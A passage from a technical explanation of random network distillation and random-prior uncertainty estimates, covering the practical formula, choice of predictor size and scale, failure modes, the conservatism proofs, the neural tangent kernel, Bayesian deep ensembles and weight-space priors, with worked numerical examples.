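$$e_i = \frac{1}{M}\,\lVert f_i(x_*) - h_i(x_*) \rVert^2 .$$

Let $\bar e$ be the mean of the $B$ errors and $s$ their standard deviation, with $B$ rather than $B-1$ in the denominator. The estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2(x_*) = \max\bigl(0,\; \bar e + \beta s - \sigma_A^2\bigr),$$

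where $\sigma_A^2$ is the noise variance and $\beta$ sets how much weight the spread between pairs gets.

Suppose two pairs have errors of 0.4 and 0.2, with $\beta = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.05. The mean is 0.3, and both errors are 0.1 away from it, so $s = 0.1$. The estimated variance is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.35, or a standard deviation of about 0.59. At a more familiar input, the errors might be 0.02 and 0.04. The sum is 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.01, and because a variance can't be negative, the formula returns zero.

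The term $\beta s$ is a safety margin. The mean of a few random errors can be too low by chance, and a wide spread between pairs suggests that chance has a large effect. With only one pair, $s$ is always zero because a single number equals its own mean, so $\beta$ has no effect. In the example, the estimate would be 0.35 with only the first pair and 0.15 with only the second.

A random network's outputs contain no noise, so the error of a predictor trained to copy them can fall to zero at a training input, as if one label had settled the function's value there. A noisy label leaves some uncertainty. In the earlier Gaussian process example, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.25, one observation left a variance of 0.2 at the training input. To represent this remaining uncertainty, the prior can include a noise term with the same variance as the label noise, so that the predictor also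 learns from noisy values.

The final step is to subtract the noise variance $\sigma_A^2$, which is 0.25 in this example. The best possible predictor has an average squared error of 0.2 against the noise-free function and 0.45 against a fresh noisy output at the same input, so subtracting 0.25 recovers the 0.2. A predictor that exactly reproduces its noisy training value has an average squared error of 0.5 against a fresh noisy output, so its estimate is 0.25, which is slightly too high. If the prior contains no noise, $\sigma_A^2$ should be zero, because subtracting a positive value would make the estimate too small.

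### Outputs, pairs and the size of the predictor

Ciosek and colleagues gave each network 512 outputs. Every output is a different random function of the input, so averaging the error over them makes the estimate depend less on any single random draw. Although the outputs share all their hidden layers, Zanger and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite width, one pair with $K$ outputs behaves like $K$ independent pairs with one output each. The average error then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/K}$ times its mean, which is 141% for one output and about 6% for 512.

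This is a good reason to think one pair can be enough, and Ciosek and colleagues found that it often is in practice. It also means that, for wide networks with 512 outputs, the spread term adds only about 6% at $\beta = 1$, however many pairs there are. Errors as different as 0.4 and 0.2 would be very unlikely for such networks.

The independence of the outputs comes from the infinite-width limit, though, where the hidden layers don't learn new features. In a network of modest width, if the prior's hidden layers happen to respond weakly to some property of the input, all 512 outputs will respond weakly to it. Adding pairs, rather than outputs, helps with this. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that with a very large number of outputs, the predictor could overfit the copying task and distort the uncertainty estimate, although the estimate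 fell during training at every output size tested.

The predictor in the 2020 paper has two more layers than the prior because it must be able to bring its error on the training inputs close to zero. If it can't, some error remains everywhere and makes it hard to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

The predictor's depth relative to the prior's may explain a disagreement in offline reinforcement learning. A study by Rezaeifar and co-authors concluded that RND separates familiar actions from unfamiliar ones too poorly to be useful. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) repeated that study's main experiment with a four-layer predictor and a four-layer prior, and found that RND separated the actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks. The only difference Nikulin and colleagues could find in the earlier study's code was a predictor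 two layers shallower than the prior. The earlier paper didn't list its settings, so they don't claim to have explained the discrepancy.

The same researchers decided against making the predictor larger because a larger one sometimes copied the prior well even where it had no data. Their inputs were short lists of numbers describing a simulated robot, not images. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) instead made the predictor slightly larger than the prior so that it could fit the training data. The predictor seems to need to be at least as large as the prior, and extra layers seem safer for images than for simple inputs. Beyond that, the evidence is a few practitioners' experience, so it is sensible to check the error on both training inputs and deliberately unusual ones.

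Römer and colleagues also put the same image encoder in front of both networks. The encoder comes from the robot's control system and stays frozen, so the random part of the prior takes in features that the controller already uses. This lets the predictor train on a small dataset, and the error reflects differences that matter to the controller instead of irrelevant changes in pixels. But if the encoder maps a strange scene to familiar features, the error stays low.

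### Scale and training settings

The *initialisation scale* controls how large the prior's random weights are. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the weights of one layer doubles the outputs, and if the predictor's outputs double too, the squared error quadruples. The scale therefore sets the prior variance, which is the uncertainty estimate when there is no relevant data. Ciosek and colleagues chose a value of 2.0 by trying a list of values (grid search). A prior chosen this way doesn't purely reflect what was plausible before the data arrived, and an application with different data may need another value.

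The predictor's own random start also contributes to the error. At an input that has no correlation with the training data, training leaves the predictor's output at its starting value. If that value and the prior's output are independent and both have variance 1, their squared difference averages 2, twice the prior variance. Zanger and colleagues show that in very wide networks of the same design, the copying error at every input is on average twice the variance of an ensemble. The excess overstates uncertainty, which is the safer error, but the two methods' raw values can't be compared without correcting for it.

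The remaining settings need less care. A $\beta$ of 1 adds one standard deviation of the errors, and with several pairs, a larger value makes the estimate more conservative. The learning rate is 0.0001, the value Burda and colleagues used. This small rate slows training but helps the error settle close to zero. When the prior contains no noise, the predictor has none to overfit, so the usual reason for stopping training early doesn't apply.

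### Cost compared with an ensemble

The number of pairs determines whether random priors take less compute than an ensemble. The table gives the number of networks, including the separate one that makes the prediction.

| Method | Networks to train | Networks to run at each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One pair | 2 | 3 |
| Five pairs | 6 | 11 |

One pair clearly needs fewer resources than the ensemble. Five pairs need more than the ensemble in both columns, and their predictors may also have extra layers. The priors add little computation during training, because they need no gradients and their outputs on a fixed training set can be computed once and stored. But if training randomly crops or flips the images, the priors have to process every altered version. A prior can be stored on disk as just the random seed that generated it, though its weights must be in memory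 whenever the system makes a prediction.

The pairs save the most computation where an ensemble would have to be large. Nikulin and colleagues mention one method for offline reinforcement learning that uses up to 500 value networks and another that uses up to 50. In the infinite-width limit, half the error of a single pair with 512 outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of 513 networks. However, the pairs don't change the prediction, so they don't provide the accuracy that an ensemble often gains from averaging.

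### How the estimate goes wrong

The easiest failure to detect is an undertrained predictor. Its error is high on the training inputs, where it should be close to zero. If the error is 0.30 on training inputs and 0.35 on unfamiliar ones, the estimate may well be conservative, but it hardly distinguishes between the two. A threshold that flags the unfamiliar inputs will also reject many familiar ones. More training, a larger predictor or a simpler prior can each reduce the training error.

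A prior can also be too simple. Suppose it is a random straight line, $f(x) = a + bx$, and the predictor is a straight line too. Two different training inputs determine the line. If the prior outputs 0.5 at $x = 0$ and 0.8 at $x = 1$, the predictor fits a slope of 0.3 and outputs 30.5 at $x = 100$, as the prior does. After two observations, the error is zero at every input.

The estimate still meets the definition of conservative, because a Bayesian model that is certain the truth is a straight line also has zero posterior variance after two noise-free observations. The fault is in assuming that only straight lines are possible. The prior should be at least as complicated as the functions that might plausibly describe the real labels, which is a reason to build it from the same kind of network that makes the predictions.

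A similar symptom can arise with a complicated prior. Burda and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful training algorithm might find a predictor that matches the random network on every input, since an exact copy would do so. The uncertainty would then vanish everywhere. Their MNIST test suggests that ordinary gradient descent doesn't do this, but the trouble that Nikulin and colleagues had with larger predictors suggests that it can happen partially. The training error can't be used to detect the problem, because it is also low when training succeeds. One can instead test whether the error rises on inputs that are certainly unfamiliar, such as noise images.

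Badly scaled inputs can make even a deep prior almost constant. Suppose one output of the prior is $\max(0, x + 1)$ and the training inputs lie between 0 and 0.001. The output varies only from 1 to 1.001, so a predictor that always outputs 1.0005 has almost no error. At $x = 0.002$, twice the largest training input, its squared error is still only about 0.000002. Burda and colleagues call normalisation crucial for random targets because a frozen network can't adjust its weights to the size of its inputs, as an ordinary network can during training. For both networks, they subtract each input dimension's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5.

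Normalisation can hide unfamiliar inputs. After clipping, a sensor reading 6 standard deviations above the mean looks the same as one 600 above it. When the training set is fixed, the mean and standard deviation should come from that set alone. If the system recomputes them for each new batch, a batch of images that are all far too dark comes out with normal brightness, and the difference is lost before the images reach the predictor.

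Finally, the estimate is in the units of the prior, not those of the label, because the labels never enter the calculation. Burda and colleagues interpret the copying error as uncertainty about a task in which every label is zero. If a network predicts house prices in thousands of pounds and its owner switches to pounds, the variance of the price becomes a million times larger, but the estimate stays the same. To report an uncertainty in pounds, the owner has to scale the prior so that its variance is plausible for house prices. Without that scaling, an estimate of 0.35 can only be compared with the estimates at other inputs.

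For some purposes that is enough. Nikulin and colleagues divide the error by a running standard deviation of the copying loss, which puts different tasks on a similar scale but doesn't convert the error to the units of any label. Römer and colleagues need only an alarm, so they set a threshold by *conformal prediction*, a method that chooses cut-offs from the scores of held-out examples. They record the error during a few successful robot runs, sum it over a short window of time, and set the threshold so that a chosen share of successful runs should stay below it from start to finish. The threshold varies over the run because the scores do. This limits the rate of false alarms without converting units, but it doesn't limit the rate of missed failures, because the calibration uses no failed runs.

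## What the conservatism guarantee proves

The proof by Ciosek and colleagues is short and assumes almost nothing about the predictor, so it holds even if the predictor is badly trained or the wrong size. It does assume a good deal about the random prior, and it applies to an average over many random priors rather than the few used in practice.

### The copying error has two parts

Take one random prior $f$ with a single output and no noise. Its predictor learns from the prior's values at the training inputs, written $f(X)$, and then outputs some number $h$ at the test input $x_*$. Someone who knew $f(X)$ and nothing else about this particular $f$ would have a posterior distribution for $f(x_*)$, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$. The copying error is the sum of two differences:

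$$f(x_*) - h = \bigl(f(x_*) - \mu\bigr) + \bigl(\mu - h\bigr) .$$

Squaring this and averaging over all the functions that agree with $f(X)$ gives three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x_*) - h)^2 \mid f(X)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x_*) - \mu)^2 \mid f(X)\bigr] + 2(\mu - h)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_*) - \mu \mid f(X)\bigr] + (\mu - h)^2 .$$

The first term is $v$ by definition. The middle term is zero, because $\mu - h$ is a fixed number once $f(X)$ is known, and $f(x_*)$ differs from its own mean by zero on average. What remains is

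$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x_*) - h)^2 \mid f(X)\bigr] = v + (\mu - h)^2 .$$

The expected error is therefore the posterior variance $v$ plus the squared distance between the predictor's output and the posterior mean. The squared distance can't be negative, so the expected error is at least $v$, and it equals $v$ only if the predictor outputs the posterior mean.

In the earlier Gaussian process example, the prior variance was 1 and the correlation between the training input and the test input was 0.8. This gave a posterior variance of 0.36 and a posterior mean of 0.8 times the observed value. Suppose that poor training leaves the predictor at 0.5 times the observed value, so it misses the posterior mean by 0.3 times that value. Because the observed value has variance 1, the second part of the expected error is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. A predictor that repeats the observed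 value has an expected error of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and one that always outputs zero has an expected error of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which is the prior variance. No predictor based on the observed value can have an expected error below 0.36.

The middle term vanishes only if the predictor depends on $f$ solely through $f$'s values at the training inputs. The predictor's random starting weights don't violate this condition, because they are independent of $f$. But if a programmer gave both networks the same layers and random seed, the predictor would start as an exact copy of the prior, and its error would be zero everywhere. Training the predictor on the test inputs would also invalidate the argument.

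The excess of 0.09 reflects the error that imperfect training adds to the prediction. Suppose the real function is itself a draw from the prior, and the prediction network has the same flaw as the predictor, so that it outputs 0.5 times the label. Its average squared error is then 0.45, the same as the copying error. The posterior variance is lower because it describes only an ideal forecaster. The two errors match only if the prediction network trains in the same way as the predictors, which is rarely quite true when one is a classifier and the other does regression.

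### From made-up labels to the real ones

The labels so far are the prior's own outputs. Lemma 1 in the 2020 paper averages over these labels too, and shows that the expected copying error is at least the *average* posterior variance over all the datasets the prior could have generated. This holds for practically any prior, but it is a limited guarantee because the user has one dataset with real labels, and the posterior variance for those labels may be higher than the average.

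A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the function is drawn from a prior with variance 1 or variance 9, and the correlation is 0.8 in both cases. After one observation, the posterior variance is 0.36 if the prior variance is 1 and 3.24 if it is 9. The best guess is 0.8 times the observed value in either case, so an ideal predictor's expected copying error is the average of the two posterior variances, 1.8. Suppose the real label is 6. That is six standard deviations from zero if the prior variance is 1 but only two if it is 9, so the prior variance is almost certainly 9 and the posterior variance is about 3.24. An estimate of 1.8 is too small for this dataset, even though Lemma 1 is true.

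Proposition 1 closes this gap by assuming that the prior is a GP. A GP's posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels, so a result that holds on average over datasets also holds for the dataset at hand.

Proposition 1 is exact only in the limit of infinite width. If we fix the random weights in the hidden layers, a random network's output is a GP whose kernel depends on those weights. A different draw of the weights gives a different kernel, so a network of ordinary width is a mixture of many GPs, much like the calm and wild families. The kernels become more alike as the layers grow wider, and they coincide in the limit. The error for a real network presumably shrinks with its width, but the proposition doesn't quantify it.

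The guarantee can also hold but be uninformative when the prior network is finite. Such a network has a limited number of weights, so in principle enough noise-free outputs could determine the whole function. The posterior variance under that exact prior would then be zero everywhere, and an error of zero would satisfy the lemma. Burda and colleagues warned about this case, in which the trained network copies the random one perfectly.

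### A single draw can fall far below the average

Suppose the predictor is ideal, so that its expected squared error equals the posterior variance. With one prior and one output, the squared error is the posterior variance times the square of a standard normal variable. This estimate falls below the posterior variance about 68% of the time, because a few large errors raise the average. About a quarter of the time, it is less than a tenth of the posterior variance. In the running example, that is an estimate below 0.036 when the correct value is 0.36. An engineer who trained a single scalar pair and expected a conservative estimate would often get one that is far too low.

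Averaging over many outputs removes most of this risk. With 512 independent outputs, the relative spread is about 6%. An ideal predictor's error still falls below the posterior variance about half the time, but it is more than an eighth below it only about one time in fifty. An imperfect predictor is less likely to underestimate the variance because its expected error is higher. If the expected error is 0.45 rather than 0.36, the chance that 512 outputs give an estimate below 0.36 is less than one in a thousand.

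Ciosek and colleagues turn this into a finite-sample corollary through *Chebyshev's inequality*, which says that a random quantity lies more than $t$ from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by $t^2$. Let $\bar e$ be the average error over the trained pairs and let $V$ be an upper bound on its variance. Setting $V/t^2$ equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ gives $t = \sqrt{V/\delta}$. Since the mean of $\bar e$ is at least $v$, it follows that

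$$v(x_*) \le \bar e + \sqrt{\frac{V}{\delta}} \qquad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta .$$

The corollary as printed in the 2020 paper adds $V/\sqrt{\delta}$ instead, without the square root on $V$. This appears to be a slip, since $\bar e$ is a squared quantity and its variance is a fourth power, so the units don't match. The printed inequality can also fail with probability well above $\delta$. For an ideal predictor with 512 outputs in the running example, $\bar e$ has standard deviation 0.0225 and variance about 0.0005. With $\delta = 0.05$, the correct margin is 0.0225/√0.05, or about 0.10. The printed margin is about 0.002, a tenth of a standard deviation, so the inequality would fail nearly half the time instead of at most 5% of the time. The correction doesn't affect Proposition 1.

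The corollary explains the spread term $\beta s$ in the practical formula but doesn't quite justify it. With $B$ pairs, the average error has a standard deviation of about $s/\sqrt{B}$, so a margin of $s$ is about $\sqrt{B}$ standard deviations of the average. For ten pairs that is about 3.2, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of an underestimate to 10%. For four pairs it is 2, and the limit is 25%. However, the inequality requires a true upper bound on the variance, which is rarely available, and $s$ is only an estimate from a handful of errors, so it can be too small by chance. The real risk is still usually well below these limits, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for any distribution, while the average of many roughly independent errors is close to normal.

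The probability also applies to each test input separately. With a failure probability of 5% and 10,000 test inputs, the corollary allows an average of 500 underestimates. These may well cluster, because neighbouring inputs share the same random priors.

### How fast the estimate shrinks

Proposition 2 shows that the estimate tends to zero as the training set and the number of pairs grow. Its main assumptions are that training reduces the average error on the training inputs to the noise variance (or to zero if the prior has no noise), and that the predictors are bounded and *Lipschitz*. A function is Lipschitz if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between those inputs.

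If both networks are Lipschitz, so is the difference between them. Without noise, the difference is zero at the training inputs, so at a test input it is at most a constant times the distance to the nearest training input. That distance goes to zero as data accumulate.

The expected error can shrink to zero only at inputs of the kind that the training data cover. If no training input ever comes close to a given input, the posterior variance there generally stays above zero, and by Proposition 1 so does the expected error. The assumption about training also excludes predictors that are too small to copy the prior.

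The rate is very slow when inputs have many dimensions. If $N$ points fill a cube in $K$ dimensions, the gaps between them shrink roughly like one over the $K$-th root of $N$, and the guarantee can't shrink faster than the gaps. Halving the gaps takes twice as much data in one dimension and about 1,000 times as much in ten.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it has 3,072 dimensions. Going from one training image to 50,000 reduces a bound of this form by only 0.35%. Halving it would take $2^{3072}$ images, a number with 925 digits. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of this space, so the relevant dimension is surely much smaller, but even with 20 dimensions, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data. For images, Proposition 2 therefore shows little more than that the estimate would eventually be right, given enough data. Experiments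 are needed to show whether the estimate is usefully small with a realistic dataset.

### Where the guarantee gives no protection

The reference model is a GP with the random network's own kernel, which can encode assumptions that nobody intended. For example, the output of a ReLU network without bias terms scales with its input, so one noise-free observation at $x$ determines the function's value at $10x$ exactly, and the posterior variance there is zero. A predictor of the same kind scales in the same way, so if it matches the prior perfectly at $x$, it also does so at $10x$, and the estimated uncertainty there is zero too. The theorem holds with equality, yet the real function may not scale this way. Softmax confidence also grows towards 1 in this direction, so a bias-free random prior would fail to detect uncertainty in one of the cases where detecting it matters most. Bias terms break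 the exact scaling, but they don't make the kernel right for the task.

The uncertainty estimate comes from the copying error, which doesn't depend on the labels. It stays the same even if the real labels vary ten times faster across the inputs than a typical draw from the prior. The only way to notice that the prior is wrong is to compare the prediction network's squared errors on held-out data with the estimated uncertainties. If the errors are consistently several times larger, the kernel or its scale is wrong. This check covers only inputs that have labels.

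The lower bound also does not cover the last step of the practical formula, which subtracts the noise variance $\sigma_A^2$. In the earlier example, subtracting the correct noise variance of 0.25 from an expected error of 0.45 recovered the posterior variance of 0.2. If the engineer instead takes the noise variance to be 0.30, the result is 0.15, which is too low to be conservative. Subtraction also makes chance errors larger relative to the estimate. A spread of 6% around 0.45 is about 0.028, which is 14% of 0.2. Skipping the subtraction, or subtracting slightly too little, makes the estimate more conservative.

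### The neural tangent kernel

Proposition 1 gives a lower bound for any predictor, but not the actual size of the error. For that we need to know what gradient descent does to the predictor, and the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) makes this calculation possible for very wide networks. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, the kernel at two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights:

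$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x') .$$

It measures how much a training step at $x'$ changes the output at $x$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, correcting the output at one input moves the output at the other by a similar amount. For gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error, the output at $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x) = -\,\Theta(x, X)\,\bigl(f(X) - y\bigr) ,$$

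where $f(X) - y$ lists the current errors on the training set. In an ordinary network, $\Theta$ changes as the weights move, so the equation is hard to solve. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to change the output, and in the limit $\Theta$ stays constant throughout training and no longer depends on the random start. The equation is then linear, and after long training the network reaches

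$$f_\infty(x_*) = f_0(x_*) + \Theta(x_*, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\bigl(y - f_0(X)\bigr) ,$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network. (The main text of Zanger and colleagues prints this with a minus sign in place of the plus, but the proof in the appendix has the right sign.)

The analysis now involves two related but different kernels. The random network's kernel, written $\kappa$ from here on, gives the covariance of the outputs *before* training, while $\Theta$ determines how training on one input changes the output at another. For example, suppose a ReLU network has one hidden layer and no bias terms, and two inputs have equal length and are about 40 degrees apart. With a suitable scale, $\kappa$ gives each output a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, as in the running example, while $\Theta$ is 2 at each input and about 1.4 between them. If training on the first input raises its output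 by 1, the output at the second rises by about 1.4/2 = 0.7.

The trained network's prediction, averaged over random initializations, is 0.7 times the label, which is exactly the posterior mean of a GP with kernel $\Theta$. The spread of predictions around this mean doesn't match the GP's posterior spread, because it comes from the random initialization, which has covariance $\kappa$. An ordinary ensemble is therefore not, in general, a Bayesian posterior, even in the infinite-width limit.

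### Why the copying error is twice an ensemble's variance

In the formula for $f_\infty$, the part that varies between ensemble members is $f_0(x_*) - 0.7 f_0(x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the training input. Its variance is

$$1 - 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.49 = 0.37 ,$$

whatever the label is.

The same formula applies to a predictor trained on the random prior's outputs. The difference between predictor and prior after training is $\epsilon_0(x_*) - 0.7\,\epsilon_0(x_1)$, where $\epsilon_0$ is their difference before training. The two networks are independent and have the same design, so the variances and covariances of $\epsilon_0$ are twice those of a single network, and the expected squared error is 2 × 0.37 = 0.74. This is the factor of two that Zanger and colleagues found between the RND error and the variance of an ensemble.

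Their paper is inconsistent about the factor of one half. The corollary on expected errors omits it and equates the full RND error with the ensemble variance, although the sketch of its proof divides by 2. The later theorem, which matches the whole distribution for $K$ outputs and $K+1$ ensemble members, correctly includes the factor.

Ciosek and colleagues' decomposition gives the same total, 0.74, as the sum of three terms. The posterior variance under $\kappa$ is 0.36. The predictor's random start adds 0.37, and the remaining 0.01 arises because gradient descent multiplies the observed value by 0.7, whereas the posterior mean multiplies it by 0.8. In this example the estimate is about twice as large as the guarantee requires, and almost all of the excess comes from the predictor's random start.

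### Bayesian deep ensembles

A GP with kernel $\Theta$ is another natural reference model, because wide networks predict its posterior mean. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, modify an ensemble so that its spread also matches that of the GP posterior. Each member's outputs at initialization have covariance $\kappa$, but the match requires $\Theta$. The method therefore adds to each member a random function $\delta$ with the missing covariance, $\Theta - \kappa$, which stays fixed while the weights are trained.

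To build $\delta$, one draws a second set of random weights, replaces those for the last layer with zeros, and takes the inner product of the result with the gradient of the untrained network:

$$\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f_0(x)^\top \theta^* .$$

The zeros are there because the last layer's contribution to $\Theta$ is exactly $\kappa$, which random initialization already provides. In the example, $\delta$ has variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.6, so the total variance is 2 and the total covariance is 1.4. After training, the variance between members is 2 − 1.4²/2 = 1.02, which equals the posterior variance of a GP with kernel $\Theta$.

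He et al. also prove that, in the infinite-width limit without label noise, the posterior variance under $\Theta$ is always the largest, followed by the variance of an ordinary ensemble and then the posterior variance under $\kappa$. The table gives the values for the example.

| Quantity at the test input | Value |
|---|---|
| Posterior variance with the random network's kernel $\kappa$ | 0.36 |
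| Variance of an ordinary ensemble | 0.37 |
| Half the expected RND error | 0.37 |
| Expected RND error | 0.74 |
| Posterior variance with the NTK $\Theta$ | 1.02 |

Whether RND is conservative thus depends on the reference model. Its expected error of 0.74 is above the posterior variance under $\kappa$, as Proposition 1 guarantees, but below the posterior variance under $\Theta$. The gap can be larger for deeper networks. For ReLU networks without bias terms, $\Theta$ at a single input is $\kappa$ times the number of weight layers. With five layers and no data, the prior variance under $\Theta$ is 5, while the expected RND error is 2. However, 5 is not necessarily the better number. Multiplying $\Theta$ by a constant leaves the noise-free prediction unchanged, so the prediction is no evidence for any particular scale.

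The larger variance helped most when the test data differed from the training data. On a toy regression problem with 20 training points in two clusters, only the modified ensemble matched the exact posterior under $\Theta$, and the others were overconfident away from the clusters. He and colleagues also trained ensembles on the first 700,000 records of a chronological flight-delay dataset and tested them on flights from progressively later in the year. The modified ensemble was slightly worse than an ordinary one on the earliest test flights and better on the later ones. The same trade-off appeared with MNIST digits mixed with images of letters, where the modified ensemble made about 0.2% more errors on the digits but far fewer confident mistakes overall. There was no clear difference with CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

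These results are reasonable evidence that ordinary ensembles can be too confident under a changed distribution. They are weaker evidence that $\Theta$ is the correct reference, because a method that reports more uncertainty everywhere will tend to do worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. For classification, He and colleagues had to tune the scale of the targets relative to the kernel, and found that changing this scale alone could trade performance on familiar data against performance on unfamiliar data.

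### A random prior that gives exact posterior samples

Zanger and colleagues apply the idea to RND by using $\delta$ as the target. The predictor's random initialization has covariance $\kappa$ and the target has covariance $\Theta - \kappa$, so their difference before training has covariance $\Theta$. After training, the error has mean zero and its variance is exactly the posterior variance under $\Theta$, which is 1.02 in the example. The factor of one half isn't needed because the two covariances add up to $\Theta$ rather than $2\Theta$. This *Bayesian RND* needs no ensemble, but its target takes more computation than an ordinary random network.

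Before squaring, each output's error is a random draw from the posterior, shifted to have mean zero. Adding it to the posterior mean gives a *posterior sample*, one plausible function given the data. Suppose the observed label is 2, so that the posterior mean at the test input is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If one output has an error of −0.9 there, the sampled function has the value 0.5. Using the same output at every input gives one consistent function, and each of the $K$ outputs gives an independent one. These samples show whether the predictions at two inputs are likely to be wrong together, which the variances at each input do not.

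The procedure needs the posterior mean, but a single trained network doesn't provide it because its predictions still depend partly on its random initialization. In *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024) correct for this by adding the untrained network's outputs to the labels, training on the sums, and subtracting the untrained network's output from the final prediction. For a wide network, this exactly cancels the effect of the random initialization.

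The same paper extends the theory to noisy labels. It adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant $\beta_N$ times the squared distance of the weights from their starting values, and shows that the result is the posterior mean for a noise variance of $N\beta_N$. With 1,000 examples and $\beta_N = 0.00025$, the implied noise variance is 0.25. Keeping the same variance with 10,000 examples requires a penalty ten times weaker. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the weights towards zero, which erased the ensemble's disagreement about the unused feature $x_2$ in the earlier example. A penalty centred on the starting values would have preserved it.

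To estimate the variance, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use almost no random targets. They start from the prior variance under $\Theta$ and subtract an estimate of how much the training data reduce it. They get this estimate by training a few extra predictors on the kernel's leading eigenvectors, which are the main patterns of variation it implies among the training inputs. Leaving out the weaker patterns, or a second term that involves the noise, makes the subtracted amount too small, so the resulting variance is too high.

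With one observation there is only one pattern. For a prior variance of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.25, the posterior variance is 0.49. The predictor outputs 0.8/1.25 = 0.64 at the test input, and the main term subtracts 0.64², or 0.41, from the prior variance, leaving a bound of 0.59. Subtracting the noise term, 0.10, as well would give the exact 0.49. If the network is wide enough and training converges, this bound holds every time, while the bound from random priors holds only on average. The evidence so far is a proof of concept on a one-dimensional regression problem, where five predictors gave uncertainty bands similar to the exact ones.

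### Does the equivalence survive at ordinary widths?

Zanger and colleagues tested their results on small two-layer networks. The training set had 10 random points in three dimensions, and the test set had 5,000. They compared an ensemble of 512 networks with one RND pair with 512 outputs, then repeated the comparison for the Bayesian versions of both. As the layers grew wider, the average squared difference between the ensemble variance and the RND error fell sharply, and the match was already improving at widths people use in practice.

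The experiment confirms the algebra, but under conditions close to the best case for the theory. It uses few training points and shallow networks, and it trains on the whole dataset at every step, as the theory assumes. Large image networks train on small random batches, and they also learn *features*, meaning their hidden layers change to suit the task. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden layers hardly change, so $\Theta$ stays fixed. Zanger and colleagues leave open the effects of feature learning and of data that keep changing during training, as they do in reinforcement learning.

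Ciosek and colleagues argue that random priors avoid the overconfidence of ensembles, and they report better results for random priors on image tasks. In the infinite-width limit there should be no such advantage, because the equivalence means that the two methods rank inputs equally well when the random prior method has as many outputs as the ensemble has members. The conservatism guarantee also holds for ordinary ensembles, at least for noise-free labels and a very large ensemble, because the ordering that He and colleagues proved implies that an ensemble's variance is never smaller than the posterior variance under $\kappa$.

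Finite width could well explain part of the conflict. In the infinite-width limit, an ensemble's disagreement doesn't depend on the labels, so its members would disagree far from the data even if every label were zero. But the small networks that Osband and colleagues trained on almost constant labels showed almost no uncertainty there. Feature learning is a plausible cause, because hidden layers that adapt to a constant label can fit it without preserving differences between inputs. A random prior gives its predictor a varied target, which makes those differences harder to discard. But small starting weights or a little weight decay would also reduce an ensemble's disagreement, so the example doesn't prove that feature learning is responsible.

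A more mundane explanation, which applies even in the limit, is that ensembles contain few networks. An ensemble of five estimates variance as noisily as a pair of networks with only four outputs, with a relative spread of about 71%, compared with 6% for 512 outputs. Suppose the true variance is 0.2 at every familiar input and 0.4 at every unfamiliar one, and that chance errors at different inputs are independent. An ensemble of five would then rank a random unfamiliar input as more uncertain than a random familiar one only 74% of the time, while a pair of networks with 512 outputs would almost never get the order wrong. Random priors could thus beat a small ensemble simply because adding outputs takes far less computation than adding networks. That is a practical advantage, but it isn't evidence that ensembles are inherently overconfident.

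The equivalence also assumes squared error and identical architectures, whereas image classifiers usually train with a logarithmic loss, and the predictors in the 2020 paper have two more layers than their priors. Any of these differences could favour one method. Zanger and colleagues don't cite the 2020 paper, so neither work addresses the conflict. A direct test would compare ensembles and random priors with the same loss, architecture, and numbers of members and outputs, while increasing the width of the networks. If random priors kept an advantage at ordinary widths and lost it as the networks grew, finite width would be the likely cause of that advantage. If the advantage disappeared once the numbers of members and outputs matched, the earlier comparison would mostly have measured the noise of small ensembles.

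## Other ways to set a prior on the functions a network computes

Prior-predictor pairs provide a variance without changing the network that makes the predictions. Other methods build the prior into the predicting model itself, so that it can produce whole plausible functions as well as a measure of their spread. Priors in neural networks are usually placed on the weights, but this gives little control over the function the network computes.

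### What independent Gaussian weights imply

A Bayesian neural network usually starts with an independent, zero-mean Gaussian prior on every weight. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, observe that researchers mostly choose such priors for computational convenience. The outputs these priors imply depend on the size of the network. Suppose a ReLU network has one hidden layer of 100 units and no bias terms, the input has length 1, and every weight has variance 1. The squared activity of a hidden unit averages 0.5, so the output has a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of about 7. With 10,000 hidden units, the same prior on each weight gives a standard deviation of about 71. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 units to the original network multiplies the output variance by 50.

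Dividing the weight variance by the width of the layer fixes the scale, but other beliefs are harder to express. For example, a GP kernel can directly encode a shopkeeper's knowledge that sales repeat every twelve months, but no obvious choice of weight variances does. Many settings of the weights also compute the same function, since reordering the hidden units doesn't change the output. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, argue that these properties make it difficult to express even a simple belief such as high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

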